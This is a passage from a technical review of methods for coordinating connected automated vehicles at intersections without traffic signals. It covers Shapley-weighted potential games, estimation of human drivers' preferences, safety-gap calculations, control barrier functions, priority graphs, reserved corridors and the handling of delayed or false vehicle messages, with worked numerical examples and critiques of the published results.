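Zanardi and colleagues also trained simulated vehicles to cross an intersection, with each vehicle learning separately. Different training runs settled on different crossing orders, and the worst result they found had a cost 1.28 times that of the best with two vehicles, 1.22 times with three and 1.18 times with four. These figures are encouraging, but they come from only five to eight successful training runs for each number of vehicles, so worse equilibria may exist.

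### What each vehicle tries to achieve

The adaptive potential game uses rewards instead of costs, so the program maximises the potential. At each planning step, a vehicle's own reward is its acceleration, minus its distance to the destination, minus a penalty for discomfort. The initial weights on these terms are 2, 1 and 0.05. The pairwise reward is the difference between the times at which two vehicles would reach their shared conflict point at their current speeds:

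|*d*_A/*v*_A − *d*_B/*v*_B|,

where *d* is distance and *v* is speed. It has an initial weight of 10. If A is 30 m away at 10 m/s and B is 40 m away at 8 m/s, they would arrive after 3 s and 5 s. The difference is 2 s, so the pairwise reward is 20.

The program sums the rewards over a planning horizon of eight steps. Each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so the eighth step ahead has 43% of the weight of the present one.

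As published, the pairwise reward has no upper limit, so it can encourage a vehicle to crawl. Suppose B is 20 m from the conflict point and slows from 2 to 1 m/s, delaying its arrival from 10 s to 20 s. If A is due after 3 s, the gap was already ample, but the reward rises by another 100. The simulated vehicles did get through, so the program presumably limits this term in a way the paper doesn't describe. The factor-of-two bound also does not apply directly, because it requires non-negative costs and an unlimited reward can make them negative.

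The formula also has no term that grows with waiting time, so, as in the 2023 method, a vehicle on a minor road is not guaranteed a turn.

### Weights from the Shapley value

A vehicle's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the group's score when vehicles join one at a time, taken over all possible joining orders.

Suppose vehicles A, B and C have individual rewards of 10, 6 and 4. The pairwise reward is 8 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 0 for B and C, so the group's score is 30. A's contribution to this score depends on which vehicles are already in the group.

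| Order of joining | What A adds |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 |
| A, C, B | 10 |
| B, A, C | 18 |
| C, A, B | 12 |
| B, C, A | 20 |
| C, B, A | 20 |
| Average | 15 |

The same calculation gives 10 for B and 5 for C, and the three values add up to the group's score.

There is a quicker way to get these numbers. A pairwise reward enters the score when the later of the two vehicles joins, and each vehicle is the later one in half of the orders. A vehicle's Shapley value is therefore its own reward plus half of each of its pairwise rewards. For A, this is 10 + 4 + 1 = 15. With eight vehicles, the program needs only 8 own rewards and 28 pairwise ones, instead of scores for all 255 possible groups. This method works as long as the rewards stay the same whichever vehicles are in the group, but it would fail if the program planned new movements for each group.

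Fang and colleagues also note that the additive score makes it unnecessary to check every group, but they add a shortcut for computers with limited power. The program treats vehicles that move alike as one unit, calculates the unit's Shapley value, and divides it in proportion to what each member would score alone. If those scores do not add up to a positive number, the program divides the value equally.

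In the example, a unit of A and B has a value of 25. Dividing it in the ratio 10 to 6 gives A 15.6 and B 9.4, close to the exact values of 15 and 10. The paper states that the error has a limit but does not specify it.

The program uses the Shapley values as weights when it chooses the vehicles' actions. It multiplies each vehicle's own reward by that vehicle's weight, and each pairwise reward by the average of the two vehicles' weights. The weight acts as a cooperation level, and a vehicle with a low weight yields more.

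The weights are meant to focus the program on vehicles that could cause a collision or deadlock. Fang and colleagues expect a vehicle inside the intersection to have a high weight because it is in more danger, and a departing vehicle to have a weight close to zero. But the published pairwise reward works against this, because the most urgent conflicts add the least to the weights. Two vehicles due at the conflict point at the same moment have a pairwise reward of 0, which adds nothing to their weights. If they are due 5 s apart, the reward is 50, which adds 25 to each vehicle's weight.

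Weights can also be negative. A vehicle with no conflicts, cruising 50 m from its destination, has a Shapley value of about −50. Multiplying its own reward by a negative weight would favour plans that keep it far from its destination. The program probably rescales the weights or uses a different formula, but the paper describes neither, so anyone reproducing the method would first have to work out how to handle negative weights.

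### Learning what human drivers want

The program cannot control human drivers, so it estimates their preferences. Each driver has one weight for their own reward and another for the pairwise rewards. Aggressive drivers put a high weight on their own reward, and cautious drivers put a high weight on the pairwise rewards.

At every step, the program predicts what each driver would do under the best joint plan and compares this with what the driver actually does. It then adjusts the two weights to bring its prediction closer to the driver's behaviour. Fang and colleagues base the adjustment on backpropagation, which trains neural networks by repeatedly changing their parameters to reduce an error.

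The published formula would not have this effect. It differentiates the predicted reward minus the observed reward with respect to the driver's weight. The observed reward does not depend on the program's estimate, so it drops out of the derivative, and the estimate would change in the same way whatever the driver did. Squaring the difference before differentiating would fix this, and the program may well do so.

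In a simulated example with four CAVs and four human drivers, the program without updates let a CAV that had already passed the stop line continue at 10 m/s. An aggressive driver kept accelerating, and the two collided. With updates, the program detected that the driver was not slowing down and made two CAVs give way. It also detected that another driver was more cautious than expected and let a CAV go ahead.

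As with estimates of social value orientation, giving way to aggressive drivers rewards them for pushing in.

### Finding the best joint action

To maximise the weighted score, the program uses a variant of sequential quadratic programming:

1. It starts from a guess and approximates the score near that point by a quadratic function, and the limits on collisions and acceleration by linear ones.
2. It adds penalties for the limits to the objective, so that it does not have to enforce each one separately.
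3. It calculates a direction that improves the result and chooses how far to move.
4. It updates its estimate of the curvature and repeats the process until the improvement is small enough or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

This is fast enough to run ten times a second. Because limits are enforced through penalties, a large gain elsewhere can outweigh a small violation, so something else has to guarantee safety.

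The method also searches only near its starting point. As in Akbari and Thunberg's map of two vehicles, small safe adjustments can improve the speeds but cannot change the passing order. The penalties may allow the search to pass through an unsafe plan to reach another order, but this is not guaranteed. If the starting guess puts A first, the result may be the best plan with A first, even if putting B first would be better.

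### Whether the weighted score is still a potential

Fang and colleagues state that adding the Shapley values turns the exact potential game into a weighted one. In a weighted potential game, when one vehicle changes its strategy, the system's score changes by a fixed positive multiple of the change in that vehicle's utility. The plan with the best system score is still an equilibrium.

The averaged weights do not meet this condition. Suppose A has a weight of 1, B has a weight of 3, and their preferences are the same. The score multiplies A's own reward by 1 and B's by 3. It would also have to multiply their pairwise reward by 1 to follow A's utility and by 3 to follow B's, but it multiplies that reward by the average, 2.

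The mismatch can reverse a decision. Suppose a manoeuvre would lower A's own reward by 1.5 and raise the pairwise reward by 1. A's utility falls by 0.5, but the system's score changes by

1 × (−1.5) + 2 × 1 = +0.5.

The program would assign A the manoeuvre even though it makes A worse off. Averaging different drivers' preferences causes a similar mismatch. The score is guaranteed to remain a potential only if all interacting vehicles have the same Shapley value and the same weight on their pairwise rewards.

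With the averaged weights, there is no longer a proof that nobody can gain by departing from the plan, although the plan may still be close to an equilibrium. Such a proof would be useful for human drivers, who do not have to follow the plan, but it matters little for CAVs, which follow the program's instructions anyway.

### Simulation results

Fang and colleagues ran 100 trials at each of six penetration rates, with about eight vehicles per trial. The vehicles started 30 to 50 m from the stop line at 6 to 10 m/s. A trial succeeded if no vehicles collided and every vehicle cleared the intersection within 40 s. The researchers also switched off each kind of update separately to see what it contributed.

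| Penetration rate | Neither update | Preference updates only | Shapley updates only | Both updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 79% | 89% | 90% | 93% |
| 50% | 87% | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| 62.5% | 88% | 86% | 90% | 97% |
| 75% | 90% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| 87.5% | 92% | 95% | 94% | 99% |
| 100% | 96% | 96% | 97% | 99% |

The last row shows roughly how much the results vary by chance. With no human drivers, there are no preferences to update, so the last two columns should be the same, but they differ by two percentage points. Differences of that size elsewhere in the table are therefore weak evidence.

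The overall effect is clearer. Across all 600 trials, there were 68 failures with neither update, 53 with only the preference updates, 45 with only the Shapley updates, and 22 with both. Both updates probably help, but the equilibrium argument is less likely to be the reason. At full penetration, switching off the Shapley updates presumably gives all vehicles equal weights, which restores the exact potential, but the success rate was slightly lower without them.

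The researchers then compared the full method with six others. The table gives the share of trials with a collision.

| Method | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive potential game | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Projected car-following model | 5% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Depth-first tree search | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 9% | 9% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
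| Cooperative game | 9% | 11% | 18% | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Temporal safety constraints | 21% | 15% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Multi-agent path finding | 23% | 18% | 19% | 6% | 5% | 0% |

The adaptive potential game had the fewest collisions at every penetration rate below 100%. According to the paper's text, the cooperative game had the highest average and maximum collision rates, but by the paper's figures both rates were higher for path finding.

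Two collisions in 600 trials is a very good result compared with the other methods, but it does not show that the method is safe enough for a road. The four highest penetration rates together had no collisions in 400 trials, which is still compatible with a true collision rate of about 0.7%. A busy intersection would have 400 encounters within hours.

If the two tables describe the same trials, the vehicles took longer than 40 s in about 20 of the 22 failures, so the method's main weakness in these tests is slow progress or deadlock. Among encounters without a collision, 1.4% had a post-encroachment time below 1 s, nearly the same as the 1.3% for the car-following model, which directly enforces a minimum distance.

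At full penetration, the average delay was 7.6 s, the lowest of all the methods. This is still substantial, since a vehicle starting 40 m from the stop line at 8 m/s would normally reach it in 5 s. Fang and colleagues claim the lowest delay at every penetration rate, but they also report slightly lower delays for path finding and temporal safety constraints when there were fewer CAVs. Those two methods had many more collisions, so they probably reduced delay by being less safe.

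The simulated human drivers belong to the three groups from the 2023 study, and each has fixed preferences. This suits a method that estimates fixed preferences from behaviour. A real driver who becomes impatient or distracted would be harder to predict. The program also receives the exact position and speed of every vehicle within 80 m, including human-driven ones.

### Tests on a track

The researchers also tested the method at a site called Tongji Small Town, with two or three real CAVs in each test. Virtual vehicles brought the total to between five and twelve. A shared digital model let the real and virtual vehicles respond to one another, and safety drivers could take over at any time.

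In a first test, run for comparison, two CAVs using a start-up's driving software met a car driven by an experienced human. All three accelerated for the first 8 s, then braked abruptly at about 10 s and came to a standstill. The human driver left first, and the two CAVs stayed stopped until their safety drivers intervened at about 24 s and 35 s.

The researchers then ran the adaptive potential game with the same types of vehicle and three virtual human-driven ones. The human driver received suggested speeds by radio but did not have to follow them. The program initially scheduled one CAV and two virtual vehicles to go first. When the third virtual vehicle kept accelerating, the program held the CAV back until that vehicle had passed. After 2 s, the human driver considered accelerating, but saw several fast vehicles approaching and decided to follow the suggested speed. All the vehicles crossed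 without a deadlock.

This test demonstrates that the program can control real vehicles in real time and adjust when a vehicle ignores the plan. It is not a fair comparison with the commercial software, because only the second run gave the human driver advice, and the paper describes just one run of each. Part of the improvement may come from the communication alone. (*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) also tests methods of this family with real hardware.)

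### Unequal interaction weights

An exact potential requires both vehicles in a pair to give the same weight to their closeness, which real vehicles may not do. For example, a small car has more reason to keep away from a lorry than the lorry has to keep away from it.

*An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (Guo, Li and Zhang, 2024) relaxes the requirement by allowing the change in a vehicle's cost to differ from the change in the shared function by up to an error α. At the plan that minimises the function, no vehicle can reduce its cost by more than α by changing its own action, because a larger reduction would also lower the function, which is already at its minimum.

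Hu and colleagues adapted this framework to vehicles in September 2026. Let *λ*_AB be the weight that A gives to its closeness to B, and *λ*_BA the weight that B gives to its closeness to A. The shared function uses the average of the two. The error is then at most

α = *T* × *K* × (the largest sum of differences |*λ*ᵢⱼ − *λ*ⱼᵢ| for any one vehicle *i*),

where *T* is the length of the planning period and *K* is the highest possible closeness cost per second before weighting. If *λ*_AB = 1, *λ*_BA = 3, *T* = 10 s and *K* = 1, either vehicle might be able to save up to 20 by departing from the plan.

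Rescaling can reduce this error. Multiplying all of a vehicle's costs by the same positive number does not change which action is best for it. If the planner multiplies A's costs by 3 and leaves B's alone, both vehicles give their closeness a weight of 3. The error disappears, and the plan that minimises the rescaled function is an exact equilibrium. In general, this requires a scaling factor *p* for each vehicle such that, for every pair,

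*p*ᵢ*λ*ᵢⱼ = *p*ⱼ*λ*ⱼᵢ.

With two vehicles, suitable factors always exist if both weights are positive, but with three they may not. Suppose A gives B a weight of 2, B gives C a weight of 2 and C gives A a weight of 2, while the reverse weights are all 1. Then *p*_B must be twice *p*_A, *p*_C twice *p*_B, and *p*_A twice *p*_C, which is impossible. For such cases, Hu and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the factors with the smallest error bound. It halves the range of possible bounds at each step, so it needs only a few steps.

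When all drivers have the same preferences, the adaptive potential game's weighted score has the form of a rescaled function with the Shapley values as scaling factors. The pairwise rewards are symmetric, so equal factors would give no error. If the pairwise reward has an upper limit, Shapley values of 1 and 3 introduce an error of up to 2*TK* for A and two thirds of *TK* for B. The plan is therefore an approximate equilibrium, and it becomes less exact as the Shapley values move further apart.

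Unequal interaction weights also weaken the guarantee on total cost. If rescaling removes the error completely, the total cost is at most

2 × (largest *p*) / (smallest *p*)

times the optimum, and a sharper version of the formula gives a limit of 4 for the vehicles with factors of 3 and 1. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues simulated nine vehicles of three sizes, in which large vehicles strongly affected the others but paid little attention to them. With the published weights, the sharper formula limits the total cost only to nearly a thousand times the optimum. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the researchers do not compare the result with the optimum.

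### Rescaling and priority in simulation

To test rescaling, Hu and colleagues made small random changes to the weights of the nine vehicles, so that no scaling could remove the error completely. The vehicles moved along a single line towards the same destination. Before rescaling, one large vehicle could have cut its cost by 65% by changing its own behaviour, and another by 50%. After rescaling, no vehicle could have cut its cost by as much as 4%.

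The total cost also fell, from 63.3 to 57.2. The large vehicles' combined cost fell by more than half and the small ones' by about 10%, but the medium-sized vehicles' cost rose by a quarter.

The intersection experiment has eight vehicles, two on each approach, all going straight. They have the same target speed, but the penalty for departing from it has a coefficient of 300 on the major road and 10 on the minor road. This coefficient is a cooperation level because it penalises a major-road vehicle 30 times as heavily for the same loss of speed. The major-road vehicles stayed close to their target speed. On the minor road, the leading vehicles sped up to clear the intersection, and the ones behind them slowed down and waited. When all the vehicles had the same coefficient, the leading vehicle on each approach went first and the others gave way as needed.

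The coefficients produced the intended priority without a separate rule for the passing order. But both vehicles in each pair have the same penalty for being close, so the game has an exact potential and the experiment does not test the new theory of unequal weights. Hu and colleagues report speeds and positions at four moments, but not delays, safety gaps or results from repeated runs.

Their vehicles are also controlled differently from those in the adaptive potential game. Each has a neural network that chooses its acceleration from the time and its own position and speed. The networks learn together from fixed starting positions, and each then acts without observing the other vehicles. This requires very little communication during the crossing, but a vehicle would not detect that another had arrived late or departed from the plan. The adaptive potential game needs far more information,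 but it replans every tenth of a second, so it can respond to such changes.

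## Turning an order into safe motion

A passing order determines which vehicle uses a conflict area first. The vehicles still need speeds that follow this order and keep them apart even if one brakes unexpectedly or a message arrives late.

In Akbari and Thunberg's scheme, the planner passes on only the ratios between the vehicles' speeds. At least one vehicle drives at top speed and the others drive proportionally slower. Each vehicle's own predictive controller then chooses steering and acceleration to stay close to the planned motion. The controllers limit acceleration, steering and sideways force, but they have no constraint against collisions. If a vehicle falls behind its plan, only the margin around the conflict area protects it from the next vehicle.

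### What the safety gap has to cover

Suppose vehicles A and B approach on crossing paths at 12 m/s, and A goes first. The conflict area is 7 m long and A is 5 m long, so A occupies the area for 1 s. The safety gap begins when A's rear leaves the area.

The gap has to let B stop in time if A gets stuck. The worst moment for A to brake is the last one at which it would still stop with its rear inside the area, because B is then at its closest. Let *v* be the speed of both vehicles, *b*_A and *b*_B their braking rates, *τ* the delay before B starts to brake, and *e* the combined error in their positions. A needs *v*²/(2*b*_A) metres to stop and B needs *v*²/(2*b*_B). Dividing the distances by the speed gives the shortest safe gap in seconds:

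*τ* + *e*/*v* + (*v*/2)(1/*b*_B − 1/*b*_A).

If B brakes harder than A, the designer should count the last term as zero.

| Part of the gap | Assumption | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A's message is 0.1 s old, and B needs 0.2 s to process it and start braking | 0.30 |
| Position error | 1 m for each vehicle | 0.17 |
| Difference in braking | A brakes at 8 m/s², B at 4 m/s² | 0.75 |
| Total | | 1.22 |

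If A hits something and stops instantly, 1/*b*_A is zero. The last term then rises to 1.5 s and the total to 1.97 s, so the 2 s safety gap in the earlier examples is just long enough. That gap plus the 1 s that A needs to clear the area is why vehicles from different roads entered 3 s apart in those examples.

Part of the delay is the mechanical lag between a command and the vehicle's response, which faster radio does not shorten. *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) identifies this lag as a limit on how closely connected vehicles can follow one another.

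A simpler rule uses a single reaction time instead of separate terms. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework for Decentralized Safe Optimal Control*, require a distance of 1.8 s times the vehicle's speed, plus a fixed distance of 10 m in their simulations. At 12 m/s, the centres of the two vehicles must be at least 31.6 m apart. The 1.8 s is generous for a CAV that responds in 0.3 s, but the basic rule has no separate term for differences in braking.

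### What a longer gap costs

The earlier batching example assumed 1.5 s between vehicles in the same stream and 3 s at each change of stream. If the second interval is *g* seconds instead, the clearing time plus the safety gap, batches of *n* vehicles give an hourly flow of

3600*n* / ((*n* − 1) × 1.5 + *g*).

The table compares *g* = 3 s with *g* = 4 s. The extra second would let B miss ten messages in a row if A sends one every 0.1 s.

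| Vehicles per batch | Flow with *g* = 3 s | Flow with *g* = 4 s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 900 | 25% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,309 | 18% |
| 4 | 1,920 | 1,694 | 12% |
| 10 | 2,182 | 2,057 | 6% |

A longer gap substantially reduces capacity when vehicles alternate one by one. If 1,000 vehicles arrive per hour, the intersection can serve them all with a 3 s gap, but with a 4 s gap the queue grows by 100 vehicles an hour. Batches of two more than make up for the extra second, because the intersection can then serve 1,309 vehicles per hour at 4 s, compared with 1,200 for single vehicles at 3 s.

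Tachet, Santi and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems*, used queuing theory to compare such schemes with traffic lights. Each vehicle receives a time slot and adjusts its speed to arrive when the slot begins. Admitting a vehicle from a different road takes about 1.47 s longer than admitting another from the same road, close to the 1.5 s difference in the example with *g* = 3 s. At traffic lights, a change of phase typically takes 5 to 8 s.

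With large batches, capacity approaches that of a single road without an intersection, which is about twice the capacity of a fixed-cycle signal. Assigning slots in order of arrival increases capacity only marginally but still reduces delay considerably.

| Arrivals per second | Average delay at fixed signal (s) | Slots in order of arrival (s) | Slots in batches (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.45 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
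| 0.40 | 10.13 | 2.12 | 1.63 |
| 0.49 | 99.76 | 5.06 | 2.57 |

The main analysis covers two single-lane roads with random arrivals and assumes that every vehicle is connected and keeps to its slot. The doubling is also an upper limit. In the formula above, the flow can never exceed 2,400 vehicles per hour, and only batches of nine or more come within 10% of that. A signal that responded to traffic would probably have done better than the fixed one. In a separate simulation, *Basic Simulation Environment for Highly Customized Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Kinematic Scenarios* found that the slot-based scheme reached its limit between 650 and 750 vehicles per hour per lane.

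Flow also depends on how much space the vehicles keep clear. Xu and colleagues' framework protects each conflict point separately. They compared it with an older method that treats the whole centre of the intersection as one zone, which two vehicles on conflicting paths may not occupy at the same time. With 270 vehicles per hour on each lane, all going straight, and the highest weight on time, the newer framework cut average travel time from 25.5 to 21.9 s but raised fuel use from 17.2 to 19.0 mL per vehicle. The smaller protected areas may not explain the whole difference, because the newer framework also corrects each trajectory continuously, while the older method plans it once.

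### Penalties and hard limits

Many of the methods in earlier sections discourage collisions with a large penalty, which other gains can outweigh. In the go-or-yield game, the penalty is 100 for a collision and 3 for waiting. If a vehicle estimates that going would cause a collision with probability *p*, the expected penalty for going is 100*p*, so the vehicle goes whenever *p* is below 3%. For the full bus, whose penalty for waiting is 30, the threshold is 30%, so the weight that gives the bus priority also makes it accept ten times the collision risk.

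A collision penalty of 10,000 lowers the thresholds to 0.03% and 0.3%, but a long enough wait can still justify a dangerous move. The result also depends on how well the vehicle estimates small probabilities.

Before the program compares costs, a hard constraint removes every plan that breaks the safety gap. The bus can still go first, but no weight can shorten the gap. Hang and colleagues' limit on time to collision is one such constraint.

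One weakness of a hard constraint is that it relies on a model of how the vehicles move and brake. Another is that sometimes no plan satisfies it, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle this.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how much safety margin a vehicle has left. It is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. For a car following another, Xu and colleagues use

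*b* = *z* − 1.8*v* − 10,

where *z* is the distance to the car ahead in metres and *v* is the follower's speed. The controller then requires

d*b*/d*t* + *γb* ≥ 0.

With *γ* = 1 per second, a margin of 5 m may shrink by at most 5 m/s, and a margin of 1 m by at most 1 m/s. The margin can approach zero but never cross it. For the following car, this becomes a limit on its acceleration *u*:

*u* ≤ (*v*_ahead − *v* + *b*) / 1.8.

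| Distance (m) | Speed of follower and car ahead (m/s) | Margin *b* (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 and 10 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 33 | 12 and 10 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| 38 | 15 and 5 | 1.0 | −5.0 |

The cars in the simulations can accelerate or brake by at most 3 m/s². The first row therefore imposes no restriction, and the second requires gentle braking. The controller computes an ideal plan without safety constraints, then at each time step picks the permitted acceleration that best follows it. For crossing paths, the required time gap grows from zero where the vehicle enters the control zone to 1.8 s at the conflict point, so the vehicle opens the gap gradually.

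In the third row, the constraint is impossible to satisfy. The car still has a positive margin, but it would have to brake at 5 m/s² and can brake at only 3 m/s². Xu and colleagues fix this by adding the distance the faster car needs to slow to the other's speed. Here that distance is (15 − 5)²/(2 × 3), or 16.7 m, so the controller would have started braking earlier.

Measurement noise can also push the margin below zero. The controller then switches to a condition that makes the margin grow until it is positive again. In that case the method recovers from a violation instead of guaranteeing that none occurs.

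*Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (2025) applies barrier functions where pedestrians cross, again with conditions simple enough to solve in real time.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, study a controller for robots on crossing corridors. The controller may violate the barrier condition by an amount called slack, subject to a penalty, so that its optimisation problem always has a solution. They show that some slack can remain however large the penalty is, because the robots can't brake any harder.

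Their remedy is to give the program a larger margin *d*₀ than the margin *d* that safety requires. If the slack never exceeds *δ*, the robots stay safe as long as

*d*₀² ≥ *d*² + *δ*/*γ*.

Their simulations use a *d*₀ of 4 m and a *γ* of 1.3. If safety required 3 m, these values would cover a slack of up to 9.1. The designer has to calculate the largest possible slack in advance, and the robots keep further apart than necessary whenever the actual slack is smaller.

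### Priority graphs and braking in time

A priority graph represents each vehicle as a point, with an arrow from vehicle A to vehicle B if A must go first. The graph sets the order but not the speeds, whereas a reservation also commits a vehicle to a particular time and speed.

Grégoire, Bonnabel and de La Fortelle (2013), in *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints*, turn such a graph into motion with one condition: at every time step, all vehicles must be able to brake to a stop without colliding or violating the order. Each vehicle tests this as follows:

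1. It assumes that it accelerates as hard as possible for one time step while all the others brake as hard as possible.
2. It assumes that every vehicle, including itself, then brakes to a stop.
3. If this imagined motion leads to no conflict with a vehicle that has priority, it accelerates. Otherwise it brakes.

Suppose B is travelling at 12 m/s and A, which has priority, could still stop inside the conflict area. B can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s², and a time step lasts 0.5 s. If B accelerated for one step, it would travel 6.4 m and reach 13.5 m/s, and would then need another 22.8 m to stop. B may therefore accelerate if it is 35 m from the area, but it has to brake if it is 25 m away. Once A is certain to clear the area even under full braking, B no longer has to wait.

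The researchers prove that vehicles starting in a safe state remain in one. In a later thesis, *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014), Grégoire proves that any vehicle may also brake harder than the rule requires, at any time and without coordinating with the others. This result is more useful for real traffic because a car can stop for a pedestrian or because its radio has failed, and the vehicles behind it in the order will still have room to stop.

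The proof assumes that the vehicle in front does nothing worse than brake fully. But a vehicle that stops dead in a crash leaves less room than one that brakes fully, as the safety gap calculation showed. To cover crashes, the designer would have to assume a much higher braking rate for the vehicle with priority.

### Reserved corridors

A third approach starts from a formal statement of what each vehicle must do. Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections*, write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always or eventually. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management* (2024), the same researchers turn the method into a safety filter, which limits what a vehicle may do without choosing its exact motion. The requirement for one vehicle is

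◇*g* ∧ □*c* ∧ □¬*d*.

The vehicle must eventually (◇) reach its exit *g*, always (□) obey the road rules *c*, and never enter the space *d* that other vehicles have already reserved. A program computes a corridor of positions, speeds and times that meets this requirement:

1. It finds all the states from which the vehicle could reach its exit while obeying the rules. It can do this in advance.
2. It removes states that would lead into corridors reserved for vehicles with higher priority.
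3. It keeps only what the vehicle can reach from its planned entry.
4. It chooses the earliest possible exit period of a fixed length and keeps only the motions that leave during that period.

While the vehicle crosses, the intersection sends it the lowest and highest acceleration that will keep it in the corridor.

Choosing the length of the exit period involves a trade-off between safety and flow. A long period gives the vehicle more freedom but blocks more space for those behind it. If the period is too short, there may be no feasible motion. There may also be none if the vehicle's proposed entry time lies outside the safe set, in which case the vehicle and the intersection have to negotiate a new time.

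The corridor also depends on the vehicle leaving on time. If it stops for a pedestrian, it may fall outside its corridor and into the time reserved for another vehicle. Grégoire's rule allows such a stop, so a corridor scheme needs an additional fallback.

In the researchers' tests with three vehicles, calculating the acceleration limits took less than 2 ms, but computing a corridor took 1.2 to 2.6 s (1.9 s on average). Each corridor depends on the earlier ones, so a single computer processing vehicles one at a time could serve about 1,860 vehicles per hour, slightly less than the flow of 1,920 for batches of four with *g* = 3 s. Faster hardware would help, but the simulated intersection was also very small, with a speed limit of 0.6 m/s.

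### When safety constraints cause a deadlock

Vehicles that always keep a safe distance can wait for one another forever. If A and B arrive together and have identical barrier conditions, each may slow down for the other until both stop. Stopping violates no constraint, so the controllers do not correct it.

One remedy is to let small differences between vehicles decide who goes first. In *Energy-efficient Merging of Connected and Automated Vehicles using Control Barrier Functions*, Rajakumar Deshpande and Jankovic (2025) let vehicles merge on a highway without a set order. The state in which they stall is unstable, so any small difference in position or speed grows until one vehicle pulls ahead. In simulations with random variations, traffic flowed better and used less energy than under first in, first out. However, the designer can't use this method to favour a bus, because nobody chooses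 who goes first.

Rostomyan and colleagues instead give each pair of robots a yielding preference, which works as a cooperation level. The preference affects the penalty on the robots' accelerations, while safety remains a constraint. They prove that the robots cannot all come to rest in a deadlock if every robot's own controller commands it to move off from a standstill and at least one robot takes precedence over all the others. The proof gives no upper limit on how long the crossing takes.

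In simulations with two robots that started at equal distances, reversing the preference also reversed the order in which they crossed. In another run, the robot with precedence failed 10 m from the centre and braked to a halt, so the other went first. If the failed robot had stopped inside the conflict area, the other would have stopped at the edge of that area. The method computed each command in 1.4 ms on average, but tests with two robots provide little evidence of how it would perform at a busy intersection.

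A fixed priority graph can lead to deadlock if it contains a cycle, in which A waits for B, B for C and C for A. The thesis proves that a graph without cycles cannot lead to deadlock. This is another reason to require a complete ranking when several streams share a level, as in Fang and colleagues' 2023 method. But the proof assumes that vehicles move when they are allowed to. If the first vehicle breaks down before the intersection, a fixed order keeps every vehicle that must follow it waiting, even though the conflict area is empty. The coordinator then has to confirm that the vehicle has stopped and remove it from the order.

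### Late, lost and false messages

All three methods need to know where the other vehicles are. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LAST-V2X*, distinguish three ways in which this information can fail:

- Messages arrive late or not at all, and the receiver can tell from the last timestamp that its information is old.
- Messages look recent, but their content is wrong.
- A vehicle sends no messages, for instance because it has no transmitter.

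A vehicle can detect old information by setting a maximum age. If messages leave every 0.1 s and take 0.05 s to arrive, losing *k* in a row makes the latest information at least 0.1*k* + 0.05 s old. With a limit of 0.5 s, five lost messages in a row trigger a fallback. The safety gap has to cover the whole 0.5 s because the vehicle relies on the old information until then.

This helps to explain why delay can do more harm than random loss. If each message independently has a 30% chance of being lost, the chance of losing five particular messages in a row is only 0.24%, whereas a constant delay of 0.5 s makes every message old. In practice, losses often come in bursts, for example when a lorry blocks the signal, so this calculation is optimistic.

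*CoSafe* (2026) shows a similar pattern in simulations of a system that intervenes with safe reference trajectories for automated vehicles. The system improved an existing driving program's score by 26.5% when 30% of messages were lost and by 26.2% with a delay of 250 ms, but by only 16.4% with a delay of 500 ms. Safety violations rose from 8 at 250 ms to 12 at 500 ms.

Messages about intentions seem to matter less than messages about position. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026), which trains vehicles to cooperate by trial and error, delayed intention messages by up to 180 ms in some tests and dropped up to half of them in others. Collisions and crossing times hardly changed. The vehicles still received each other's positions, with a 60 ms delay and 3% loss, so they could presumably work out much of what they had missed. A lost request mattered most when the passing order was in doubt because vehicles on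 conflicting paths wanted to enter at the same time.

The delay a vehicle can tolerate also depends on what a message contains. *CADET* (2026) simulates a car that has to react when the car ahead brakes. When the following car relied on a remote computer to interpret its camera images, 30 to 50 ms of processing and up to 100 ms of network delay together exceeded the time available for a safe response. There were no collisions at any delay tested when the leading car sent a braking message directly.

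Good communication between vehicles can reduce how often a safety filter has to intervene. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the filter is a barrier function that overrides a learned driving program when necessary. It intervened 18.7% of the time without messages and 11.4% with them. The researchers trained the program with random delays, and it remained stable on real hardware even when the delays differed from those in training.

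False messages are harder to handle than late ones. A false position can cause a crash, while a passenger who exaggerates urgency can only gain an unfair place in the order. If A reports that it is 10 m further ahead than it really is, at 12 m/s it will clear the area 0.83 s later than B expects, which uses up more than 40% of a 2 s safety gap.

Digital signatures let a receiver check that a message comes from a registered sender and that nobody has changed it. A signed timestamp also exposes old messages that an attacker has recorded and resent. But a signed message can still be false, because a registered vehicle may have a faulty sensor or be under an attacker's control.

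Receivers therefore need to check whether a message is plausible. A car 60 m from the intersection cannot be 40 m from it a tenth of a second later. Vehicles and roadside units can also compare reported positions with what their own cameras and radar detect. If the sources disagree, the safest response is to treat the conflict area as occupied. An attacker could exploit this caution by inventing vehicles that keep everyone waiting, so the operator also needs a way to identify and exclude senders of false messages.

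### Falling back to a stop

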